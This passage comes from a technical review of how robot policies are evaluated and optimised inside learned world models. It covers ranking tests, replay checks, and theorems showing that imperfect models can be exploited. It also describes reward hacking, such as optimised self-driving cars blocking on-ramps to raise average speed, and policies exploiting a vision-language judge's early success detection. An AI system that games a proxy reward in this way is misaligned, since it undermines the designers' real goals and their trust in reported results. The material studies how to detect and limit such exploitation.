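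Even when a policy's success rate in the model matches its real one, the model can misrank later versions if the policy fails for different reasons in each. Suppose the real robot often loses its grip on the drawer handle, while the robot in the model grips well but pushes in the wrong direction. A new version with a firmer grip would improve in reality but not in the model, so the model would rank it too low.

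The last part of the benchmark measured how sharply success changes when an object's position, orientation or size changes slightly. Zhang, Tang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of neighbouring RoboTwin conditions between which a policy's success rate had differed by at least 30 points. The world models underestimated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2 percent). For one policy, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut success from 100 percent to zero. Four models predicted an increase, one no change, and two a drop of 20 points.

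The 95.2 percent figure comes from conditions selected for a large change, which even a model with random errors would usually understate. After choosing the pairs, the researchers measured the simulator's rates again with new random seeds. This removes chance extremes from the reference rates, but a model with random errors would still usually understate the change. The direction of the change is a fairer test, and the models did poorly on it too. The best of them got the direction right for 68.5 percent of changes in position, 59.0 percent in orientation and 75.8 percent in size.

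### A sequence of checks

A laboratory can first split the results by policy family and by task, since this needs no new rollouts. If the model orders policies well within each family but ranks one whole family too high, the laboratory can still use it to choose the best checkpoint in each family, then compare those checkpoints in real trials.

The next step is to check the judge, because the remaining checks depend on its verdicts. People should score a sample of real and generated rollouts without knowing the judge's verdicts, and the sample should include successes and failures from every task. Scardecchia and Yang checked their judge on real videos, but generated videos need their own check because they contain distortions that real ones lack. Xu and colleagues used an automatic measure that compares the generated ending with recorded endings, and it exaggerated how often one model's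 videos showed failing actions as successes. The measure classed 13 of 15 failing actions as successes, while the majority of three human raters saw success in eight.

The laboratory can then replay recorded real actions in the model, starting from the recorded first image. Since the policy isn't involved, any difference from the real recording comes from the model's prediction of what those actions do. Differences late in a replay are harder to interpret, because the recorded actions were responses to real events and may no longer fit a generated scene that went wrong earlier. The replays must include failed attempts, because only those can show the model generating a success where the real attempt failed.

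Duan and colleagues replayed actions in this way for robots and human hands, using recordings in which about 40 percent of the human-operated attempts failed. Every model reproduced the movement of the arm or hand better than the movement of the objects. On the AgiBot G2 robot, the model Cosmos 3 scored 89 out of 100 for the position of the arm and 45 for the objects. Checking only whether the generated arm follows its commands would miss most of this error. The study's automatic measures agreed with people's choices between two videos in 88 to 93 percent of cases.

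After the replays, the laboratory can run the same policies in closed loop from the same starting images. Suppose a policy shuts the drawer in 50 percent of real trials. If the model shows 75 percent even when it replays the recorded actions, it mispredicts their consequences. If the replays show 50 percent but the closed-loop rollouts show 75 percent, the error arises when the policy reacts to generated images. If the reference is a simulator, the laboratory can also take the actions the policy chose inside the model and execute them in the simulator from the same start, as Liu and colleagues did. This shows whether the model generated the right outcome for those actions.

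Shortening the horizon shows how much of the error builds up over time. Stopping early would count slow successes as failures, so it is better to start the model from a real image later in a recorded episode, for example a few seconds before the drawer shuts. If agreement then improves greatly, accumulated error is the likely cause. Reka's *WorldModelGym* uses a related method, feeding real observations back into the model at intervals and recording how much each one reduces the divergence.

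The horizon can also change how world models rank. In the AgiBot replays, the overall score of the leading model, GE-Sim 2.0, fell from 86 over the first 10 seconds to 63 over 120 seconds, and the other models scored between 27 and 35 at 120 seconds. Cosmos 3 ranked second up to 60 seconds, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds.

### What retraining has repaired

Including recorded failures in training has reduced invented success in BWM and in the models repaired in *GroundedDream* and *World Models Dream of Success*. But more failures alone may not be enough. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* reports that existing designs still capture the effects of actions poorly even with extra failure data, and attributes this to how they feed actions into the network. That is consistent with the small gain Xu and colleagues got from fresh policy failures.

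Developers have also made generated arms follow their commands more closely. Li, Li and colleagues corrected the camera positions in existing recordings, which cut the average error in the robot hand's position from 7.7 to 4.6 pixels on AgiBot data. Ma and colleagues found that faithful responses to actions over long rollouts matter more than realistic images.

Predicting what happens to the objects remains harder. Picking up small fruit was the weakest task for GE-Sim 2.0 and other models in *WorldOracle*. When Xu and colleagues retrained their model, it did not improve on failures caused by a shaking gripper. For failures caused by a tilted wrist, retraining cut the share with a high success score from 94 to 24 percent, but 82 percent of the videos were still closer to a success than a failure on the automatic measure. A repair learned on picking up a cup also gave no clear benefit for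 picking up a cube.

Long tasks also remain difficult. After the repair by Liu and colleagues, the chance of scoring a success above a failure was 0.85 on 12-second rollouts but 0.665 on rollouts of about 26 seconds.

None of these three repairs has been tested by having the repaired model rank several policies that were also run on a real robot. Liu and colleagues and Li, Li and colleagues compared success rates with those from simulators, and Xu and colleagues state that they did not test policy ranking. A laboratory that retrains its model therefore has to repeat the ranking test, preferably with policies that were not used to find the fault.

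## Policies optimised inside the model

Suppose a model predicts the values of 100 policies exactly, but for one more it predicts a reward that does not exist and ranks that policy first. A test on 20 of the 101 policies, chosen at random, will miss the overrated one about 80 percent of the time and show perfect agreement between predicted and true values. An optimiser that maximises predicted value over all 101 will always pick the overrated policy.

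To optimise a policy inside a model, a program repeatedly runs the policy there and adjusts it to increase the predicted return. Every adjustment creates a new policy, so the search covers far more policies than a ranking test can. The search also favours policies with high predicted returns, including those whose predictions are high only because the model is wrong. Model exploitation occurs when the search ends at a policy that does well in the model but badly in reality.

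Ma and Zhao prove a general version of the toy case. If a fraction p of all candidates is badly overrated, the chance that the top-ranked of N candidates is one of them can be roughly N × p, until it nears 1. Such errors can therefore be rare in a random test even when the top-ranked candidate is likely to be badly overrated.

### Why inversions are almost unavoidable

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation as an inversion. A model is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

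V(π) > V(π′) but V̂(π′) > V̂(π)

where V is the real value and V̂ the predicted one. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, not that an optimiser ever finds it.

The paper's main theorem is about sets in which a policy can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose the drawer policy has two adjustable settings, speed and grip force. In reality, one more unit of speed adds 3 points of success and one more unit of grip adds 1. In the model, speed adds 1 point and grip adds 3. If speed goes up by two units and grip goes down by two, real success rises by 6 − 2 = 4 points but predicted success changes by 2 − 6 = −4, so the old and new settings form an inversion.

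The gradient of the real value is (3, 1), and the gradient of the predicted value is (1, 3). Whenever two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. A model without inversions must therefore have gradients that point in the same direction as the real gradients at every policy in the set.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues then show that if the gradients agree in direction throughout even one small region of policies, the two value functions must order all policies identically. This follows because, with finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. An imperfect model therefore has an inversion unless it orders every policy exactly as the real environment does, or one of the two value functions is constant. Limiting the search to nearly optimal policies, or to policies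 that rarely act at random, does not rule out inversions.

A finite pool of finished policies contains no small region of neighbouring policies, so a model can rank it perfectly, as PrimeSim did with eight. Bhamidipaty and colleagues asked when such a pool allows a model whose ranking differs from the real one only by tying some policies. For reward functions, an earlier theorem guarantees that a reward function like this exists under mild conditions, but there is no such guarantee for learned models. In one of their counterexamples, with two states and three policies, every possible model gives the same strict order, so no model that only adds ties can exist. They leave the general conditions open.

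The theorem also does not imply that optimising in the model makes the policy worse. The two policies in an inversion may differ by only a millionth of a point, or lie in a part of the policy space that no optimiser visits. Even a large disagreement can be harmless. In the example with two settings, an optimiser that follows the model's gradient adds three units of grip for every unit of speed, which raises predicted success by 10 points and real success by 6. The model is exploitable by the definition, but optimising in it still improves the policy. Following the model's gradient starts to lower real success only when it points more than 90 degrees away from the real gradient.

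### How long a horizon is safe

Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduce a tolerance ε to separate large inversions from negligible ones. A model is ε-exploitable if it ranks two policies in the wrong order and both the real gap and the predicted gap between them exceed ε. They then derive a safe horizon, the longest effective horizon 1/(1−γ) at which the model cannot be ε-exploitable.

The derivation takes only a few lines. Let h be the effective horizon, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any single transition. If the model's rewards are correct, the tight version of the simulation lemma limits the error in any policy's value to

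B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ)

For a reversal with both gaps above ε, the model's errors on the two policies have to add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so such a reversal is impossible if B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. The highest possible value at that horizon is 11, so the tolerated inversion is 9 percent of the scale.

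| Largest transition error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 3.7 steps |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 10.6 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 32 steps |

A model has to be a hundred times more accurate to be safe over an effective horizon about ten times as long. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a simpler but slightly too strict rule that the effective horizon should stay below √(ε/δ).

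Unlike any ranking test, this guarantee covers every policy, including those an optimiser has not yet found. But it is hard to use because δ is the largest error anywhere, which nobody can measure for a video model of a kitchen. The formula also allows for a reward at every step, while the drawer task gives only one. Its values therefore never exceed 1, so a tolerance of 1 rules out nothing. With a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the same argument adapted to a single reward gives a safe horizon of about 12 steps, still far short of a typical robot rollout. Beyond that horizon, large inversions are possible but not inevitable, because the formula describes the worst case. Experiments are needed to find out whether they occur.

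### An experiment with 45 policies

Ariq and Ahmad tested one kind of model first on existing policies and then on policies optimised inside it. They used two tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, making a simulated cheetah run and a simulated figure walk, and treated the suite's physics simulator as the real environment. For each task, they trained policies with three standard algorithms (SAC, TD3 and PPO), using three random seeds each, and kept five checkpoints from every run, which gave 45 policies. The learned model was an ensemble of five networks trained on 500,000 recorded transitions. They ran each policy for 128 rollouts in the model and 50 in the simulator, each 500 steps long.

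The model ranked existing policies well. The Kendall correlation was 0.962 for running and 0.800 for walking, so it ordered about 2 and 10 percent of the 990 policy pairs wrongly. Its calibration on the walking task was much worse than its ranking. The best real return for walking was 171.0, but the highest prediction for any policy was 136.5, so the model underestimated the best policy's return by at least 34 points.

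Related policies shared much of this error, so it cancelled when they were compared. For pairs of walking checkpoints from the same training run, the error in the predicted gap was only 11 percent of the sum of the two policies' separate errors. For running, it was 67 percent. As described earlier, the remaining errors caused more regret in larger pools on walking but not on running.

The cancellation did not extend to single trials. Ariq and Ahmad started different policies from the same initial conditions and checked whether the model's errors in those matched trials rose and fell together. The average correlation was only 0.007 for running and 0.090 for walking, and matching the trials changed the standard deviation of the comparison by less than 3 percent. This is probably because two policies soon move differently even from the same start, so the model makes different errors about each.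 A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model that ranks policies well will also reduce the number of real trials it needs.

For the stress test, ten policies per task were each trained for another 500 gradient steps inside the frozen model.

| Average change after optimisation | Running | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Real return | −22.4 | −28.5 |
| Predicted return | −4.6 | −17.5 |

The policies got worse, and the model showed only part of the decline. Ariq and Ahmad report inversion rates of 30 and 20 percent, presumably three and two of the ten before-and-after comparisons. Checks with two or four real trials per policy detected none of the failures. Eight trials detected two thirds of them on running and none on walking.

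The optimiser didn't raise the average predicted return, so this result differs from the classic pattern, in which the predicted return climbs while the real return falls. Ariq and Ahmad conclude that the test shows serious ranking failures but not systematic upward exploitation. A poorly tuned optimiser could produce a similar decline, and 500 steps is a short run.

One running policy came closer to the classic pattern. Its real return dropped from 328.8 to 150.0 while its predicted return rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9. These figures may be on another scale, because they lie far outside the range of 40 to 116 that the paper gives for real returns on this task. If the averages in the table use the same scale as these figures, this one policy accounts for about four fifths of the average loss on running.

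*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives a clearer example of the classic pattern, though with a learned judge rather than a learned environment. A policy trained on a simulated assembly task with rewards from a vision-language model alone. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, because the judge kept detecting success too early. Robot world models often use judges of this kind, so an optimiser can exploit the judge's errors even when the generated video is accurate.

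### When searching harder makes the choice worse

In a fixed pool with normally distributed errors, the optimiser's curse makes the model's prediction for the selected policy too high, but a larger pool still yields a better policy on average. Rare, very large errors can make a larger pool yield a worse policy on average.

Suppose a set of policies has real values that average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with those values. The model also gives one policy in 1,000 a false score above every ordinary prediction, regardless of the policy's real value.

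| Policies searched | Chance of including an overrated one | Expected real value of the choice | Without the false scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 64 | 64 |
| 100 | 10% | 70 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 61 | 79 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 50 | 85 |

A search through 100 policies gains 20 points over a random choice, and a search through 10,000 gains nothing.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out the general theory. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They treat a prediction as the real value plus an independent error, and select only candidates whose prediction exceeds some threshold. The effect of raising the threshold depends on the tail of the error distribution. A tail is heavy if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

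If the error has a sufficiently light tail, such as that of a normal distribution, a very high prediction usually requires both a good candidate and a favourable error. The expected real value of the selected candidates then keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, without limit if real values have no upper limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and heavier than that of the real values, a very high prediction most likely comes from one enormous error. The selected candidates are then only average, and the gain from selection shrinks to zero as selection becomes stricter.

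Kwa and colleagues also simulated this by choosing the candidate with the highest prediction out of N, for N up to 65,536. In most settings, the real values had twice the standard deviation of the errors, so predictions and real values had a correlation of about 0.89 before selection. With normally distributed errors, the chosen candidate's real value rose steadily with N. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first and then, in five of six cases, began to fall when N reached around 100 to 1,000. With an extremely heavy-tailed error distribution, selection never helped.

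How bad this gets also depends on the type of search. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), choosing the best of n samples avoids the most severe form of the problem if the tail falls off at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. The selected sample's score can then grow no faster than a power of log n. This limits how inflated the score can be but doesn't guarantee that the sample's real value improves. None of the heavy-tailed errors in the simulation by Kwa and colleagues meet the tail condition.

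A robot world model may not have heavy-tailed errors in this strict sense. A predicted success rate can't exceed 100 percent, which rules out unlimited errors but not errors like those in the table. The two language reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. But testing a few policies provides almost no information about the tail, and whether more optimisation helps depends on the tail.

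### Correlation that breaks down under optimisation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in terms of how optimisation destroys the correlation between a proxy reward and the reward the designer wants. The idea carries over to learned models, because Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that any exploitable model can be recast as a case of reward hacking, though not every case of reward hacking can be recast as an exploitable model.

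The definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as the one a laboratory already uses. A proxy reward is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the base policy.

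One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars try to improve the flow. The true reward is short journey times, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two are correlated under normal driving. But the optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, which let the motorway traffic move fast while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The correlation had held only because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good.

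The correlation here is across moments in one policy's behaviour, so it isn't the correlation across policies that a ranking test measures. Both describe only the behaviour that went into them, though, and Laidlaw and colleagues can say how quickly the guarantee fades as behaviour changes. Measure improvements over the base policy in standard deviations of its per-step reward. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy improvement − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) )

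The quantity χ² measures how much the frequencies of situations and actions under the new policy differ from those under the base policy. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical. If the new policy spends all its time in half of the base policy's experience, in the same proportions as before, χ² is 1, and if it does so in a tenth, χ² is 9. If the new policy does things the base policy never did, the formula gives no guarantee.

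Suppose the correlation r is 0.9 and the proxy improves by 1 standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true improvement is at least (1 − 0.44)/0.9 = 0.63. If χ² = 9, the lower bound falls to −0.34 at the same correlation, so the policy could have become worse.

One safeguard, based on the formula, is to subtract a penalty for high χ² during optimisation. Designers more often penalise changes in the actions a policy chooses in each situation, but small changes in action can lead over time to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, policies that gave only slightly less insulin at each step pushed blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

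| True reward (higher is better) | Traffic, thousands | Insulin, thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.3 | −72.6 |
| Optimised without a penalty | −57.4 | −599.0 |
| χ² penalty on actions only | −1.3 | −74.8 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.2 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.9 | −43.4 |

The results with a penalty are for whichever of several penalty strengths gave the highest true reward. A laboratory would need real trials to find that strength, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

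Kwa and colleagues also point out that the KL divergence, a common penalty, grows only slowly when a policy makes a rare action more frequent. If errors have heavy tails, a policy can behave normally almost all the time, occasionally do something with an enormous false reward, and incur almost no penalty. The χ² penalty grows much faster in such cases.

### Ways to limit exploitation

A laboratory that optimises inside a world model has a few practical options, and most recent systems combine them.

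One way to limit exploitation of the model's errors is to keep rollouts short. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes an established method that starts brief model rollouts from recorded real states, so that the policy never depends on distant predictions. The safe-horizon formula also favours short rollouts. However, a critic then has to estimate the remaining reward, and an optimiser can exploit the critic's errors too.

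*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapted this for robots. It starts some rollouts near the critical moments of a task, especially in states where the current policy has failed. A rollout from the beginning of the task may have drifted so far by the time of the grasp that the model shows a success that would not happen. *WoVR* also refits the model once. The model first learns from 1,500 trajectories of the starting policy, the policy improves inside it, and the model then learns from 1,000 trajectories of the improved policy.

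They compared WoVR with WMPO, an earlier method that spends all 2,500 trajectories on a fixed model. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Policy | LIBERO, average | LIBERO, long tasks | Franka robot | AgileX robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5 | 13.8 | 51.1 | 15.5 |
| After WMPO | 50.9 | 13.8 | 64.5 | 18.9 |
| After WoVR | 69.5 | 35.8 | 80.0 | 28.9 |

WMPO gained nothing on the long tasks, as would be expected if model errors accumulate. Its gain of 3.4 points on the AgileX robot is within the noise of 90 trials. WoVR improved the policy everywhere. But it also uses a different, visually more accurate video model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the restarts and the refitting.

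*GroundedDream* isolates the effect of a better model more cleanly, because the starting policy and the reward model stay the same. Liu and colleagues optimised a policy for a two-armed AgileX robot inside their world model, both before and after repairing the model with recordings of successes and failures. The world model's training data came from 80 real trajectories. Averaged over four tasks, optimising in the repaired model raised real success by 20 points over the starting policy, while optimising in the unrepaired model still raised it by 8 points.

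Another option is to lower the reward wherever the model seems unreliable. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a detector that gives each chunk of generated video a hallucination score H, and reduces the reward R to

R̂ = (1 − αH) × R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a success in a chunk with a score of 0.8 earns only a fifth of its normal reward.

Other penalties use disagreement between several predictions. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) gets these predictions from a single model and critic by running the model for zero, one, two or more steps before the critic estimates the remaining return. If the model and critic are both accurate, the estimates agree, so a wide spread is a sign of error in at least one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, since a critic trained only on the model's rollouts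 tends to share the model's mistakes.

Penalising uncertainty doesn't always improve policy selection. When Ariq and Ahmad subtracted ensemble disagreement from the estimates they used to rank their fixed policies, normalised regret fell only from 0.069 to 0.064 on walking and rose from 0.0004 to 0.0026 on running. Such penalties may matter more during optimisation, which can lead the policy into unfamiliar situations. But an optimiser can also find errors that the detector or the ensemble misses.

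A new ranking test is still needed after any of these measures, because refitting changes the model and optimisation changes the policies. Yu and colleagues recommend that a benchmark include four groups of policies: those that produced the training data, a fixed set ranging from weak to strong, some that behave differently from the data, and some optimised inside the model. Most ranking tests leave out the last group.

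### The exploitability gap

For optimised policies, Yu and colleagues propose a simple measure, the exploitability gap:

XGap = V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)

Here π̂ is the optimised policy. A large positive gap means π̂'s predicted value is much too high. They recommend reporting the gap next to the policy lift, which is the real value of π̂ minus that of the starting policy.

A policy can improve in reality even when the model overestimates its performance. Suppose optimisation raises a policy's real success rate from 50 to 65 percent, while the model predicts 90 percent. The lift is 15 points, and the gap between the predicted and real success rates is 25. The laboratory has a better policy, but it shouldn't promise a 90 percent success rate, and further optimisation in the same model looks risky.

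Measuring the gap before and after optimisation is more informative than measuring it once, because a single measurement includes ordinary miscalibration. A model that overrates every policy by 20 points has a gap of 20 even if nothing has been exploited. In the stress test by Ariq and Ahmad, the gap widened by an average of 17.9 points on running and 11.1 on walking, which reveals exploitation even though the predictions went down.

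Yu and colleagues surveyed roughly forty papers and found essentially none that reported this gap. They counted from the metrics in their own tables and did not search every appendix, so they may have missed a few. They list *WoVR* as reporting only video quality and final success. A high final success rate shows that the optimisation worked but doesn't measure how far the model's predictions had drifted from reality by the end.

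A few papers outside that survey do measure it, with very different results. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright, using three seeds with ten episodes each. The differences were small, which the paper attributes to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step.

*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) found much larger gaps in the Atari game Pong, where final scores range from −21 to 21. It used 48 random seeds to run a policy that the DIAMOND system had trained inside a generated version of the game. The average gap ranged from 0.6 to 23.9 points across six sets of results, and the model never predicted too low a score. In a cube-moving task, a planner using another model failed on 23 of 30 problems, and that model had predicted success on 21 of those 23.

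Estimating the gap precisely on real robots takes many trials. Yu and colleagues suggest, at a minimum, running the rollouts that the model scores highest on the robot and reporting whether they succeed.

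## Checking the chosen policy with real trials

Suppose the drawer laboratory has chosen a policy with its model and can run 300 more trials on the robot. It could use them all on that policy, divide them among several promising policies, or use some to check how well the model works for choosing policies. The best split depends on the result of the ranking test and on what the laboratory wants to claim.

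### Predictions may propose, only measurements may certify

Ma and Zhao divide a search into proposal, which means deciding what to try next, and certification, which means ruling candidates out, stopping the search and reporting a result. Under their rule, predictions may guide proposals without restriction, but only real measurements may certify anything. They prove that a search following this rule reaches a wrong conclusion at most 5 percent of the time if it uses 95 percent confidence intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them. This holds for any model, even one built to mislead, so the only harm a bad model can do is waste trials.

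A counterexample shows what happens when a laboratory counts model rollouts as real trials. Policy A always fails in reality and policy B always succeeds, but the model predicts the reverse. The laboratory adds one model rollout of each policy per round and stops when the confidence intervals for their success rates no longer overlap. With a 97.5 percent Hoeffding interval for each policy, this takes nine rounds. A's interval then starts at 0.507 and B's ends at 0.493, so the laboratory certifies A, the policy that always fails, without using the robot.

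Pooling real trials with model rollouts is a milder version of this mistake, and an easier one to make. If a policy succeeds in 8 of 20 real trials and in 384 of 480 model rollouts, pooling them gives a success rate of 78 percent with an apparent standard error of 2 points. The real trials alone give 40 percent, with a standard error of 11 points.

The rule also limits what a shortlist can prove. If the model picks five policies out of fifty, real trials of those five can show which of them is best, but not that the other 45 are worse. Ariq and Ahmad call such a result shortlist-conditional, and call a result global only if real trials also cover every excluded policy. For a fixed list of unrelated candidates, Ma and Zhao prove that predictions can't remove the need for these extra trials, because each candidate needs real evidence of its own. Most laboratories will therefore be able to make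 only the shortlist-conditional claim.

### Auditing random policies or chosen ones

A laboratory that uses the model to pick the best of 100 new checkpoints every week may want to know how often those choices are wrong. It can find out with an audit, a set of fresh real trials that are not used to train the model or the policies.

One design draws policies at random, measures each and counts how many the model overrates by more than some tolerance, say 10 points. Ma and Zhao recommend copying the way the laboratory will use the model:

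1. Draw a pool of the usual size.
2. Pick the policy with the highest prediction.
3. Measure only that policy, and count a failure if the prediction was more than 10 points too high.
4. Repeat with a new pool.

If the true failure rate were 5 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in n audited choices would be 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at n = 59. About 60 audited choices without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. If one choice fails, the same conclusion requires 93 audited choices in total.

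Testing random policies gives much weaker evidence because errors that are rare among all policies can be common among the chosen ones. In the worst case, fewer than 5 percent of the policies chosen from pools of 100 will be bad only if the model overrates fewer than about 0.05 percent of all policies. To support a rate that low, a tester would need to try about 5,840 random policies without a failure, about a hundred times as many as when testing chosen policies.

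A random audit can also overstate the risk of a bad choice, since an overrated policy near the bottom of the ranking never gets chosen. One cautious predictor in Ma and Zhao's experiments overrated 4.8 percent of random candidates but never led to a bad choice. In another case, two predictors of the same type, trained in the same way, overrated 24.7 and 25.2 percent of random candidates. With pools of 1,000 candidates, the chosen candidate was never overrated for one predictor and always overrated for the other.

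In those experiments, a single measurement gave a candidate's exact value, but estimating a policy's value takes many trials. If the laboratory runs each chosen policy 100 times, for a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, 60 audited choices take 6,000 trials, or twelve days on an automated station like AutoEval. That is worthwhile only for a laboratory that makes the same kind of choice repeatedly. For a single choice, testing the chosen policy itself takes far fewer trials.

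If the laboratory only wants to know the average overstatement, it can use fewer trials by running each of the 60 chosen policies once. If the predictions average 80 percent and 39 of the 60 trials succeed, the model overstates the chosen policies' success rates by about 15 points on average, with a standard error of 6 points. This doesn't show whether a few policies are much worse than predicted or many are slightly worse.

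### Not overrated is not the same as best

Even a perfect result on this kind of audit shows only that the chosen policies do roughly as well as predicted. If the model predicts 60 for a policy worth 60 and 50 for a policy worth 85, choosing the first gives the predicted result but a regret of 25 points. A model that overrates every policy by 20 points fails the audit but still always picks the best one.

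Showing that the model rarely misses a much better candidate is harder, because nobody knows the best candidate in each pool. Ma and Zhao measure the chosen candidate and one fresh random candidate, and record the rate, q, at which the fresh one is better by more than a tolerance. Any of the N candidates in a pool could be the one that was missed, so the chance of a serious miss is at most N × q.

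To keep the chance of a serious miss in a pool of 100 to 10 percent, q has to be below 0.1 percent. Supporting this at 95 percent confidence takes 2,995 rounds without a single such event, or 5,990 measurements at two per round. In the same simulated search problems, about 250 measurements were enough to show that the chosen candidates were not overrated. Ma and Zhao also prove that, in the worst case, no audit design can guarantee against missed candidates with substantially fewer measurements.

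Failing this second audit is only weak evidence against a model, because even a perfect model can fail it. With no tolerance and no ties, a fresh candidate beats the best of 99 others one time in 100, so N × q is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A tolerance lowers q, but not always by enough. In one simulated problem with several nearly equal peaks, the bound stayed at about 0.73 even for exact predictions.

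A laboratory that mainly wants to avoid bad policies can aim for a minimum value instead. It measures 120 chosen candidates and uses the twelfth-lowest value as a floor. It can then be 95 percent confident that at most 20 percent of future choices will fall below that floor, whatever model made the predictions. Policy trials are noisy, so the laboratory has to adjust the floor. With 100 success-or-failure trials per policy, it would lower the floor by 12 points under Ma and Zhao's formula, and up to 25 percent of choices might still fall below it.

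### How well the audit worked in design tasks

Ma and Zhao also used the 432 predictors mentioned earlier to compare their audit with R². The candidates were 1,152 settings of one learning program, 576 settings of another and 15,625 neural network designs. For each task, they trained half of the predictors on a representative sample and half only on below-average candidates. The table gives the range of absolute rank correlations between each diagnostic and the regret of choosing from pools of 100, across the six combinations of task and training sample.

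| Diagnostic | Rank correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| How often a fresh candidate beats the chosen one, many rounds | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| The same, 120 rounds | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Share of random pairs in the wrong order | 0.56 to 0.86 |
| R² | 0.33 to 0.80 |

The first row is unsurprising, because with enough rounds the audit almost directly measures the regret it is supposed to predict. The second row is better evidence, since the audit used only 240 measurements over 120 rounds and still did better than R² in all six conditions.

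A separate experiment on the first task tested the rule about proposals. A search guided by a good predictor reached the target quality after 94 measurements, compared with 204 for random search. A predictor trained only on poor candidates made the search slower than random for most of the budget, but the recommendations were still based on measured values. When the researchers used that predictor to choose a candidate without measuring any, the predicted score was 0.43 and the actual score was 0.34.

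With noisy measurements, proving that a choice was within 5 percent of the objective's range took 480,555 measurements on average, while the searches without this proof were limited to 340.

All of these are design tasks in which no policy acts on generated observations, so errors can't build up over a rollout. Ma and Zhao extend the certification rule mathematically to choosing among policies, treating each real episode as one noisy measurement, but they don't test that case experimentally.

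### Correcting a predicted gap

Ma and Zhao's rule does not forbid using predictions in a final comparison if real trials have measured and corrected their error. Ariq and Ahmad give such a correction for two policies, π and μ. The laboratory runs both policies from the same starting conditions, on the robot and in the model, and calculates

corrected gap = V̂(π) − V̂(μ) + average of [ (G_π − Ĝ_π) − (G_μ − Ĝ_μ) ]

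Here G is the return of a real trial, Ĝ is the return of the matching model rollout, and the predicted values V̂ come from many other model rollouts. Suppose the model predicts success rates of 70 percent for π and 60 percent for μ. In the matched trials, π does 15 points worse on the robot than in the model, and μ does 1 point better. The corrected gap between π and μ is 10 − 15 − 1 = −6 points, so μ is probably the better policy.

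The correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the model is. It doesn't necessarily save trials. Let Y be the difference between the two policies' real returns in one matched trial, and M the difference between their returns in the model. The corrected gap has a random error that depends on

Var(Y − M) = Var(Y) + Var(M) − 2 Cov(Y, M)

while a comparison from real trials alone depends on Var(Y). If Y and M have the same variance and their correlation is r, the ratio of the two is 2(1 − r), so the correction saves trials only when r is above 0.5. Below that, it adds more noise than it removes. Multiplying the model's part by a suitable coefficient reduces the ratio to 1 − r², which is never above 1. But the laboratory has to estimate that coefficient from real trials too.

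| Correlation r between Y and M | Trials needed, plain correction | Trials needed, best coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 140% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% |

The percentages are relative to using real trials alone. This correlation is between individual trials, not across policies. A similar correlation was close to zero in the 45-policy experiment, even though the model ranked the policies well.

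In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea on a real robot to estimate the average score of one policy at a time. Their method, SureSim, used a hand-built physics simulator, 60 matched pairs of real and simulated results, and hundreds of additional simulated results. It saved over 25 percent of the real trials when the correlation between matched results was 0.72, over 20 percent when it was 0.59, and none when it was −0.05.

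The last two figures come from the same robot and policy. The only difference is that, for one of them, the researchers left out one of the four starting positions, which was hard both in reality and in simulation. Without that position, the simulator could not predict which of the remaining trials would go well. A laboratory should therefore measure the correlation under the conditions it cares about before it runs thousands of simulated rollouts.

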